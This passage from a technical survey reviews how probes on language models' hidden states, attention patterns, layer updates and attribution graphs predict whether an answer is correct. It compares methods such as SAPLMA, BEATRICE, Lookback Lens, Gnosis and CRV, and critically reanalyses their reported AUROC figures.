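Here μ is the midpoint of the two averages, and a high score predicts a correct answer. The method estimates only two averages, so 160 questions were enough for stable results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

The probe was trained on TriviaQA and tested on other questions, using six models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. It was compared with two baselines, one that used only the text of the question and one that used the confidence the model reported when asked. On questions about people's birth years, which country a city is in, and Olympic medals, the probe beat the better baseline by 4 to 22 AUROC points, depending on the model and the topic. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, no method did much better than chance.

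The trivia probe beat the baselines by 28 to 39 points on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and arithmetic correctness correspond to different directions in the activations. Similarly, P(IK) trained on trivia alone had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on GSM8K. The probes therefore seem to struggle with problems that take several steps, where the outcome depends on work the model has not yet done. Training P(IK) on trivia, arithmetic, text completion and programming together raised its AUROC on GSM8K to 0.752, so a more varied training set recovers part of the loss.

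Programming tasks also take many steps, but Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, found that the hidden state before the first token of code strongly predicted whether the code would pass its tests. The base network, Qwen3-4B, passed the tests on 40% of 444 tasks. A logistic regression on the last prompt token predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. To test how much the probe relied on length, Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from each entry of the hidden state and retrained the probe, which still reached 0.842.

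The subtraction corrects only for length. The tasks have three levels of difficulty, and a probe could score well just by detecting the hard ones, so a baseline that includes difficulty level would be a more demanding test. The reported margin of ±0.008 covers only the variation between 50 random splits of the same tasks. A standard formula gives a margin of roughly ±0.03 for a new set of 444 tasks.

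The last prompt token's hidden state is much more useful for predicting errors in some models than in others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reported the 2.4-point gain over prompt features mentioned earlier for Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA and another set of factual questions, the gain for Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 points, 2.2 times Qwen3-1.7B's gain on one set and 5.7 times on the other. Size does not explain the difference, because a Qwen model with 4 billion weights gained about as much as the smaller one. Training may explain it, because Llama's developers taught the model to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen describe no such step.

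When a model samples several answers to the same question, the hidden state at the last prompt token is the same for all of them, so a probe at that position gives right and wrong answers the same score.

### At the answer's own tokens

Orgad and colleagues looked for the part of an answer where errors are easiest to detect. They define the exact answer tokens as those whose change would alter whether the answer is right. In a sentence about Connecticut's capital, these are the tokens of "Hartford". In practice, they had a language model find them. They then trained linear probes at different tokens of four models, choosing the layer on validation data. The AUROC values for two of these models were:

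| Predictor | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, pronouns | Mistral 7B, math | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, pronouns | Llama 3 8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the whole answer | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token written | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
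| Probe, end of exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe scores highest at the exact answer in every column. Its score is fairly high right after the question, falls as the model writes the opening words, peaks at the exact answer, then drops before rising slightly at the end. Probing the last token instead, as most earlier studies did, lowers Mistral's score on trivia by 0.14.

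Part of this improvement comes from choosing the right tokens, which can also help predictors that don't use hidden states. On Mistral's trivia answers, using only the logits of the exact answer raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75. When both predictors use the exact answer, the probe's AUROC for Llama is higher than the logits' by 0.04 on trivia and 0.06 on math.

The lead is 0.32 on the pronoun questions, which come from WinoBias, a test of whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. A model that follows a stereotype may be equally confident when the stereotype fits and when it misleads. A probe that can tell these two cases apart would find many of the errors, as in the earlier example of two groups with the same confidence.

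Positions other than the exact answer are also usable. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports consistent trends across three positions: just before the exact answer, at its last token and at the end of the whole answer. This means the findings point in the same direction at each position, but one position could still give clearly higher scores than the others.

A language model's hidden states apparently reveal its uncertainty more clearly than the errors it makes consistently. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Probes identified questions with more than ten different answers at an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the range was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the same wrong answer made up at least half of the samples. Output probabilities are least likely to reveal these consistent errors, and a white-box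 predictor would be most useful for detecting them.

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether a model can encode the right answer while giving a wrong one. For each question, they used the error probe to choose among the 30 sampled answers. On all three tasks, this was more accurate than taking Mistral's usual answer, a random sample or a majority vote. The gains were small where the model was usually right, and reached 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions where wrong answers were more common than the right one or competed with it. The size of these gains partly reflects how the groups were formed, because a majority vote is wrong by definition when one wrong answer makes up half the samples. The improvement over all questions is better evidence of such encoding. It means the activations at a rarely sampled right answer differ from those at a frequent wrong one in a way a linear probe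 can use.

These probes do not carry over well to other tasks. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely beat the logits, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Their measure also overstates how well the probes transfer, because it counts a consistently reversed ranking as a success and so cannot fall below 0.5. They conclude that a model has several separate signals of correctness rather than a universal one.

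In multiple-choice questions, the best token to probe depends on what the probe should detect. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes to predict a model's choice, not its errors. The probes could read the chosen option's place in the list from the middle layers right after the list ended. They could read the letter to output only from late layers, just before the answer. When the researchers shuffled the letters and left the options in place, probes at the end of the list still found the chosen option but not its new letter. A model can therefore select the right option and still output the wrong letter, and a probe at the end of the list might miss that mistake.

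### During reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before their final answer and often reach several intermediate answers on the way. A probe that judges these could tell a model when to stop. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built one as follows:

1. Split the reasoning into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to open a new attempt.
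2. Have another language model extract the intermediate answer from each chunk and compare it with the reference.
3. Take the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token.
4. Train a small classifier to predict whether the intermediate answer is right.

The AUROC values below are for a model with 8 billion parameters derived from Llama. GSM8K, MATH and AIME are sets of math problems, listed from easiest to hardest, and KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

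| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probe trained on KnowLogic ranks answers better on all three math sets than on KnowLogic itself, and on AIME it matches a probe trained on AIME (0.80). So the low values in the last column reflect a weak signal on the logic puzzles more than a failure to transfer, although Zhang and colleagues write that the probes do not transfer reliably between logic and math. Calibration did get worse, with an expected calibration error of at most 0.14 when training and test data came from the same set, but up to 0.31 when they did not.

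The probe also works before the intermediate answer appears, though less well. On MATH, its accuracy was 65% after the first tenth of a chunk's paragraphs, 69% halfway through, 74% near the end and 79% at the answer. The gain at the end makes sense if the calculation itself often determines whether the answer is correct.

Probes on an ordinary Llama model of the same size did much worse on MATH, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. But the reasoning model's hidden states also follow a much longer text, which may contain visible signs of trouble or success. For example, a result the model has reached three times in a row is more likely to be right, and anyone reading the text can see the repetition.

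*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how easily a probe can end up checking an answer that is already on the page. The looped model was supposed to give its answer on a marked final line, and the probe read everything before that line. On a set of logic questions, 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. A limit on the number of tokens caused a second problem. When the model could write only 224 tokens on GSM8K, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of its readable answers did, so many of the supposed errors were simply unfinished. (Di Cicco's tasks had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which could have had a similar effect.)

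A stricter test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities. Question difficulty could account for much of this, but it cannot explain why the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. A language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens from their text did about as well.

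### The choice of layer

Middle and later layers usually work best for language models. Beyond that, the best layer differs from model to model. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested the layers of three models on supplied answers, half of the comparison being correct answers and half false ones. Together with the results of Azaria and Mitchell and of Di Cicco, this gives:

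| Base network | Number of layers | Token that the probe reads | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | last token of a supplied statement | 16 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | last token of a supplied statement | 20 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | last token of its own sentence | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | last token of a supplied answer | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | last token of a supplied answer | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | last token of a supplied answer | 18 |
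| Qwen3-4B | 36 | last token of the prompt | 30 (of 29 to 36) |

The usual explanation is that early layers do not yet represent what the text means, while the last ones specialize in predicting the next token. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the same pattern in activations from before the answer. Early layers did poorly, and scores levelled off around the middle of the network.

The exact choice of layer matters little near the best one. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, always using the middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941, against 0.952 for the best layer. The eight layers Di Cicco tested all scored between 0.873 and 0.878 in cross-validation. The last layer can be worse. Using it for SAPLMA on supplied statements lowered accuracy from 71% to 64% with OPT and from 83% to 71% with Llama 2.

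Azaria and Mitchell could not explain why the best layer moved from 20 to 28 when they tested on sentences that OPT had generated. They report that the difference between the two layers is statistically significant, but they trained each classifier 14 times and tested it on the same 245 sentences each time. If their significance test compares those runs, it accounts for variation from random starting weights but not from the choice of sentences. The AUROC values, 0.761 for layer 28 and 0.718 for layer 20, are close enough that a different set of sentences might reverse their order.

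The best token and layer vary more among code models. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one set of programming tasks and tested them on another. The last token of the whole output worked best for two of the three models, while the last token of the code itself worked best for Code Llama. Using deeper layers helped a great deal for Magicoder but hardly at all for DeepSeek Coder.

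The looped model allows a study of depth by probing the same layer on successive passes. A layer 8 probe that ranks finished answers put the best one first 40% of the time on the first pass and 56% on the second, compared with 28% for guessing. A probe trained on the last pass also works almost as well on the first pass as one trained on the first pass. Later passes seem to strengthen an existing signal without changing its direction much.

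No rule gives the best layer in advance, so researchers have to choose it from the data, without using the test examples. If they try 32 layers and report the best test score, that score is partly luck. Di Cicco therefore selected the layer separately within each training split. Layer 30 was selected in only 16 of the 50 splits, as one would expect when neighbouring layers are nearly equivalent.

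### The choice of classifier

If the best token and layer differ between models, a classifier could learn where to look. Vu and colleagues' method, AUTOPROBE, does this with attention pooling. It collects hidden states at four tokens (the first and last of the output, and the first and last of the code) from regularly spaced layers. Each hidden state hᵢ gets a weight

αᵢ = exp(a · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(a · hⱼ)

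where training sets the vector a together with the classifier. AUTOPROBE then combines the weighted states αᵢhᵢ into one vector and predicts from it whether the code is right.

On one model, the learned weights raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.69 to 0.76. Using all tokens instead of four lowered the score by several points and took far more memory. With the same pooled vector, logistic regression scored 0.77 and a small neural network 0.76, so the benefit came from selecting the states, not from a more complex classifier.

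AUTOPROBE's advantage over a fixed position is less consistent. Vu and colleagues compared it with a probe that always reads the last token at the last layer. For four of six models, AUTOPROBE predicted more accurately whether stand-alone programs passed their tests. Its average accuracy was 67%, compared with 64% for the fixed probe.

The AUTOPROBE paper reports an average accuracy of 82% on code that has to fit into a larger project, and calls the method robust. But about 82% of the generated code in that dataset is wrong, so a predictor that always answers "wrong" would be equally accurate if the test split has the same proportion. AUTOPROBE does better on F1, which penalizes such a predictor, scoring roughly 0.78 against the predictor's 0.73.

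Simpler classifiers work well in other studies. Zhang and colleagues tried networks with different numbers of hidden units and often selected one with none, which is a linear probe. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random, SAPLMA's larger network still reached 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, so it had enough capacity to memorize some of the noise.

Lee and colleagues offer an explanation for the success of simple probes. They found that the difference between hidden states of right and wrong answers is mostly one shift of the mean, along the same line that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use for their score. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the AUROC values were:

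| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean difference only | 0.834 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Learned attention across layers | 0.928 |
| Average of the logistic regressions on the five best layers | 0.954 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean difference | 0.499 |

Logistic regression is guaranteed to give the result in the last row, so that result doesn't prove their claim that the shift is necessary. Removing the mean difference gives right and wrong answers the same average hidden state in the training data. The slope of the loss is then zero when all weights are zero, and because the loss has a single minimum, training ends there whatever else the hidden states contain. Only a nonlinear classifier could show whether anything useful remains.

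The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 is more informative. A direction along which right and wrong answers have the same mean can still improve a prediction. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is s + n, where s is 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones and n is noise, and a second entry is n alone. The second entry is useless for prediction by itself, but subtracting it from the first leaves exactly s. Linear discriminant analysis does this in general by replacing the mean difference δ with Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ describes how the entries vary together within each group. With about 4,000 entries, Σ is hard to estimate, which is why the penalty on large weights helps. The gap also suggests that the score in *No Answer Needed* doesn't use all the available information.

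All of these figures come from datasets that pair each question with a correct and a false answer, and the model only reads the answers. Such pairs can make detection too easy, because the two kinds of answer may differ in style as well as truth. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to this setting and note that others have found neural networks better than linear probes at detecting single false tokens in text a model wrote freely.

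## Adding attention, layer updates and circuit features to hidden states

The forward pass that produces hidden states also produces attention weights, output probabilities and a separate contribution from each layer. A meta-model can take all of these as input, but they help only if they contain information about errors that is missing from the hidden state. Liu and colleagues tested this with BEATRICE, a detector that uses four families of signals from a single forward pass.

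### Four families of signals

For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Its value after layer ℓ is the hidden state h(ℓ), and each layer adds two vectors to it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

The vector a comes from the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel and bring in information from earlier tokens. The vector m comes from its feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. BEATRICE uses the following features at each token:

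- The hidden state of one layer. Validation data favoured layer 17.
- Five statistics of the output probabilities. If π(w) is the probability of token w, and v is the token that the model outputs, these are π(v), −log π(v), the entropy −Σ π(w) log π(w), the largest π(w), and the gap between the two largest.
- The contributions of all layers. For each added vector g, the features are its length ‖g‖ and its push toward the output token, Δ(g) = u · (N(h + g) − N(h)). Here h is the residual stream before the addition, N is the normalization step before the output layer, and u holds the output weights for v.
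- Attention between the question, the answer and, if there is one, a retrieved passage. If a head at one token gives weight α(s) to token s, its mass on another part of the text is the sum of α(s) over that part. The entropy is −Σ ᾱ(s) log ᾱ(s), where ᾱ(s) are the same weights rescaled to sum to 1. Two similar numbers describe the attention that a token receives.

Suppose a head at an answer token gives weights of 0.3 and 0.1 to two question tokens and none to the rest of the question. Its mass on the question is 0.4. The rescaled weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.56. The entropy would be higher if the head spread its attention over more tokens.

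Two of the five probability statistics are redundant at the answer's tokens. The base network always outputs its most probable token, so π(v) equals the largest probability, and −log π(v) can be computed from π(v).

Liu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, called an encoder, on each of the 15 possible combinations of the four feature families to predict whether the model's answer was correct. They then built an ensemble by adding one encoder at a time until the validation score stopped improving. When the model answered from memory, the ensemble contained three encoders, all of which took the hidden state as input.

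### What each family adds

The base network was Qwen3.5-9B. The training data consisted of 30,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, which require combining several facts. Liu and colleagues tested the detector on new questions from these datasets and on three held-out datasets of simpler questions: PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They compared it with 23 other detectors, including SAPLMA, and also trained classifiers on the text alone. The AUROC values for answers from memory include:

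| Predictor | Training datasets | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of question and answer | 0.831 | 0.849 | 0.771 | 0.765 |
| SAPLMA (hidden states) | 0.795 | 0.889 | 0.785 | 0.843 |
| Encoder with hidden state only | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble without hidden state | 0.832 | 0.900 | 0.754 | 0.825 |
| One encoder with all four families | 0.839 | 0.913 | 0.813 | 0.870 |
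| BEATRICE | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |

On the training datasets, the other three feature families can almost replace the hidden state. Together they score 0.832, compared with 0.834 for the hidden state alone and 0.839 for all four families. The signals must overlap heavily, because combining two predictors that score this high would help far more if their information were independent.

The hidden state matters more on new datasets. On Natural Questions, removing it lowers AUROC from 0.814 to 0.754, while removing the other three families lowers it only to 0.795. One possible reason is that the attention features depend on the length of each part of the text, which differs between datasets. That the hidden-state encoder transfers well is also consistent with Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills, since all six datasets consist of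 factual questions.

Changing how the detector reads the hidden state can help as much as adding other signals. On the training datasets, the hidden-state encoder beats SAPLMA by 0.039, and adding the other three families of signals gains another 0.005. On Natural Questions, the encoder beats SAPLMA by 0.010, and the other families add 0.019.

Liu and colleagues report that combining signals improves AUROC by 0.016 to 0.021 on the held-out datasets, but only three of the six gains calculated from their ablation results fall in that range. The gains are 0.007, 0.019 and 0.015 when the model answers from memory, and 0.007, 0.016 and 0.020 when it also receives a passage containing supporting evidence, for an average of 0.014. In their significance tests, which use slightly different scores, the gain on TriviaQA from memory is 0.010, and neither gain on PopQA is distinguishable from zero.

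They also present the signals as complementary because each weaker family correctly classifies a third to a half of the answers that the hidden-state detector gets wrong, but a random detector would get half of them right. In this test, every detector flags exactly as many answers as are actually wrong, so it has as many missed errors as false alarms. About 70% of the answers from memory are wrong, so a random detector would flag 70% of answers. It would catch 70% of the hidden-state detector's missed errors and clear 30% of its false alarms, which is half of its mistakes overall. Weaker detectors that get fewer than half right therefore tend to repeat the hidden-state detector's mistakes. The small gains from the full ensemble are better evidence that the signals complement each other.

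Among pairs without the hidden state, the most useful combination was token probabilities and attention. An encoder given both beat the better of the two single-family encoders in 17 of 20 comparisons, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Pairs that included the hidden state gained almost nothing over the hidden state alone.

BEATRICE did not win everywhere. On TriviaQA from memory, a method that samples ten more answers and measures their agreement reached 0.921, compared with BEATRICE's 0.874. With a different base network, Gemma 4 E4B, SAPLMA beat BEATRICE on Natural Questions by 0.866 to 0.853. (Liu and colleagues also use BEATRICE's scores to decide when a model should retrieve documents.)

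### Answer tokens and surface text

To find which tokens carry the signal, Liu and colleagues set the features of one part of the text to zero and retrained the detector. When the model answered from memory, removing the answer's tokens lowered AUROC on the training datasets from 0.839 to 0.831, and removing the question's tokens lowered it to 0.837. The detector that scored 0.831 had only the question's tokens, so most of the predictive information is available before the answer begins, although Liu and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated in the answer. The answer's tokens matter more on TriviaQA, where removing them lowered AUROC by 0.032.

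With a retrieved passage, removing the answer also doesn't always hurt performance the most. On Natural Questions, it lowers performance by 0.012, compared with 0.016 for removing the question and 0.013 for removing the passage. Attention passes information forward, so the hidden states at the remaining tokens can include information from the removed ones. The experiment therefore does not show where the signal originates.

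The strongest text-only classifier for answers from memory was a fine-tuned language model with 110 million weights. It scored within 0.008 of BEATRICE on the training datasets, so internal signals added little there, but it trailed by 0.043 to 0.109 on the held-out datasets. When the text included a retrieved passage, the same classifier fell to 0.620 on Natural Questions, while a simpler classifier based on word counts scored 0.833 and BEATRICE scored 0.896. The fine-tuned model had apparently fitted features of the training datasets that did not carry over to other datasets. Internal signals transferred better, at least between sets of factual questions.

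### Attention to the source text

If a model summarizes an article, one might expect it to attend less to the article when it adds something the article does not support. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a detector from this idea. Suppose the context, such as an article, has N tokens and the model has written n tokens so far. For each attention head, let A be its average weight on a context token and B its average weight on a token the model has written:

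A = (total attention on the context) / N

B = (total attention on the new tokens) / n

lookback ratio = A / (A + B)

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each one over a stretch of text and train a logistic regression on the averages to predict whether the stretch contains an unsupported claim.

The ratio depends on how far the answer has progressed as well as on the share of attention given to the context. If a head gives 60% of its attention to 100 context tokens and 40% to 20 new ones, A is 0.006, B is 0.02 and the ratio is 0.23. With 80 new tokens and the same split, B falls to 0.005 and the ratio rises to 0.55. Part of what the classifier learns may therefore be the token's position in the answer.

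They trained the detector on summaries and answers by Llama 2 7B, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported parts. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the hidden states of layer 28. The table shows AUROC on the task used for training and on the other task. "Marked spans" are either entirely supported or entirely unsupported, while "windows" are eight tokens long and can contain both supported and unsupported text.

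| Features and training task | Marked spans, same task | Marked spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, questions | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Lookback ratios, questions | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Hidden state, summaries | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |
| Lookback ratios, summaries | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |

On marked spans, neither kind of feature is consistently better. On windows, which are closer to real use, hidden states do much better than lookback ratios on the training task but fall almost to chance on the other task. Lookback ratios lose less, though their score of 0.66 is still weak. A summary of attention leaves out most of what the text is about, so a classifier has fewer ways to fit the topic or style of one dataset.

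The ranking of methods also depends on the base network. When Liu and colleagues tested Lookback Lens on questions with a retrieved passage, it scored below SAPLMA with Qwen3.5-9B (0.851 against 0.892) but above it with Gemma 4 E4B (0.948 against 0.908). On Gemma it also beat BEATRICE, which scored 0.935.

Attention to a passage can also mislead an error predictor. Liu and colleagues found that their attention features favour answers that appear word for word in the passage. On Natural Questions, adding a passage lowered the model's accuracy from 43% to 33%, and 45% of the wrong answers were copied from the passage. The attention features never corrected the detector's verdict on these copied errors. Lookback Lens was designed to detect claims the source does not support, but an answer can be supported by its source and still be wrong.

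The signal seems to be spread across many attention heads. In an attention-only encoder, the eight most influential heads accounted for 8.3% of the total influence on the score, compared with the 6.3% expected if all heads had equal influence.

A classifier trained on these features is still specific to one network, because heads in the same position do different things in different models. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback features in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For a sample token, the correlation between the two models' features at matching head positions was only 0.04. The paper's detector therefore ignores the order of the heads within each layer.

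### How each layer updates the hidden state

The hidden state is a running sum, so two tokens can have similar hidden states even if different layers produced them. Some detectors look at the individual additions instead. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, compare the direction of each update with the layer's attention:

1. Compute the layer's total update at token i, Δxᵢ = a + m.
2. For every token j in the text, measure how far the update points along that token's hidden state: pⱼ = (Δxᵢ · xⱼ) / ‖xⱼ‖.
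3. Turn these values into a probability distribution with softmax.
4. Average the layer's attention weights over its heads to get a second distribution over the same tokens.
5. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ. The calculation uses only the tokens with the most attention.

The resulting ICR score is low when the update points toward the hidden states of the tokens that the layer attends to. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drives the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward network adds stored knowledge. The score does not directly measure which component drives the update, because the feed-forward network's output can also point toward those hidden states.

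Averaging the score over tokens gives one number per layer. A neural network with fewer than 16,000 weights predicts errors from these numbers. Across three language models and four datasets, it beat SAPLMA in 10 of 12 comparisons. For Gemma 2 9B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, its AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.718 for SAPLMA. SAPLMA scored higher on TriviaQA for the other two models, with 0.823 against 0.768 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.765 against 0.733 on Llama 3 8B.

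Most of the ICR Probe's performance comes from the layer updates. Replacing the attention distribution with a uniform one lowered AUROC on Gemma 2 by 0.03 to 0.06, to between 0.77 and 0.80. The probe also transferred somewhat better than SAPLMA, losing an average of 8.6% on a new dataset, compared with 10.2% for SAPLMA. The advantage is modest, but it suggests that reducing thousands of numbers per layer to one removes some features specific to one dataset.

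*TriLens* (2026) compresses each layer to three numbers. It applies the network's final normalization and output weights to the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output, as if each were the final hidden state. This technique, known as the logit lens, gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *TriLens* then computes the entropy of each of the three sets of probabilities, so a 32-layer model yields 96 numbers per token.

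### Reading the whole answer

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* introduces Gnosis, a meta-model with about 5 million weights that combines final-layer hidden states from every token with attention maps from many layers. It shrinks both to a fixed size, so checking a long chain of reasoning takes little more computation than checking a short answer. One network extracts patterns from the sequence of hidden states. Another summarizes each attention map using measures such as how widely attention spreads and how much of it goes to nearby tokens. It then combines these summaries across heads and layers.

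For Qwen3 1.7B, the AUROC values on competition math, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, were:

| Predictor | Math | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the output probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gnosis, hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gnosis, attention only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
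| Gnosis, both | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Adding attention to the hidden states doesn't improve predictions on trivia, where the answers are short. It adds 0.03 on math, but the five competitions in that test have fewer than 200 different problems, so a gap of this size could be noise. The comparison also favours attention, because Gnosis takes attention maps from throughout the network but hidden states only from the last layer, which is often not the best one. Hidden states from the middle layers might therefore supply some of what attention adds.

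Gnosis beats the final-token probe by 9 to 16 points here, although the paper states a range of 7 to 18. The paper concludes that correctness is a property of the full generation rather than of its last token. Architecture explains at least part of the gap. A small neural network given the average of the hidden states scored 0.82, compared with 0.92 for the full hidden-state network, even though both use every token.

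### Graphs of the computation

Instead of collecting separate activations, a detector can trace how they influence one another. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used this approach to classify single steps of reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B:

1. Replace each feed-forward network with a transcoder, a wider network that imitates it but has only a few active units at a time. Each transcoder here has 131,072 units, called features, of which 128 can be active for a given token. Single features are often easier to interpret than ordinary neurons.
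2. After the model writes a reasoning step, trace backwards from its output to find which features and input tokens influenced it most. The result is an attribution graph, with features and tokens as nodes and influences as weighted edges.
3. Describe the graph by a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strong they are, how densely they connect and how long the paths from input to output are. The list also includes the top output probability and the entropy of the output.
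4. Train boosted trees to predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

They tested the method, called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification or CRV, on true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and the word problems of GSM8K. The AUROC values include:

| Predictor | True-or-false | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.549 |
| Energy | 0.511 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
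| Linear probe on the average hidden state | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

CRV clearly beats the output-based scores, which need no training. Its advantage over hidden states is less clear, because the hidden-state probe is suspiciously weak. On two of the three datasets, the probe's best layer was the token embeddings, which are the vectors for each token before the network has processed any context. Their average reveals little more than which words the step contains. Errors were also rare, with roughly 250 wrong steps among 126,624 in the true-or-false set, too few to fit a probe with 4,096 inputs well. A better control would train the same boosted trees on simple activation statistics, without any graph.

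The graph's shape may also matter less than the paper's emphasis on structure suggests. Removing the numbers that describe connections lowered the arithmetic AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the statistics on the features' activations and influence lowered it to 0.883.

Zhao and colleagues also built graphs at the last token before each step. This reduced AUROC to 0.860 on arithmetic, as one would expect if the graph records a faulty calculation. It made almost no difference on GSM8K (0.703 before, 0.702 after), where the graph may mostly reflect how hard the next step is.

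The method transfers poorly between tasks. Trained on arithmetic, it scored 0.570 on GSM8K, below the energy score. Trained on GSM8K, it scored 0.458 on the true-or-false expressions, which is worse than guessing. On arithmetic and GSM8K, a classifier trained on all three datasets did about as well as the specialized ones, so one model can learn several patterns of error if it has examples of each.

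Even on arithmetic, CRV flags 37% of the correct steps when it is set to catch 95% of the errors. Since 1.2% of the steps are wrong, in 10,000 steps it would catch 114 of the 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues say CRV takes too much computation for practical checking and intend it as a research tool.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies a similar idea to answers based on retrieved documents. It reports that correct answers tend to have deeper, better-connected graphs than unfaithful ones, and trains a graph neural network to tell the two apart.

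### What is readable and what the model uses

Research on how language models work internally suggests why some of these signals exist. The neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied lower a model's confidence by lengthening the final hidden vector in directions that the output weights map to nearly zero. Suppose the two leading tokens have scores of 60 and 54, which the normalization step divides by 3. The logits are then 20 and 18, and the larger probability is 0.88. If these neurons raise the divisor to 4, the logits become 15 and 13.5, and the probability falls to 0.82.

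BEATRICE's layer contributions can reflect this change. The last feed-forward output g becomes longer, and Δ(g) falls because the formula includes the normalization step. The output probability also falls, but it would fall the same way if the second answer had more support. Layer contributions could help separate these two causes of low confidence, but no experiment described here tests whether that distinction helps predict errors.

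A probe's signal may also come from the model's familiarity with the subject of a question. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) summarizes a finding by Ferrando and colleagues (2024) that some directions in a model's activations separate entities it knows about from entities it doesn't. The paper also cites evidence that weak attention to an entity's name is associated with a lack of knowledge about it. A probe that picked up either signal could predict errors about obscure people before the model starts to answer, but it would help little with arithmetic or common misconceptions about famous people. This is consistent with *No Answer Needed*, where the trivia probe failed on grade-school math problems.

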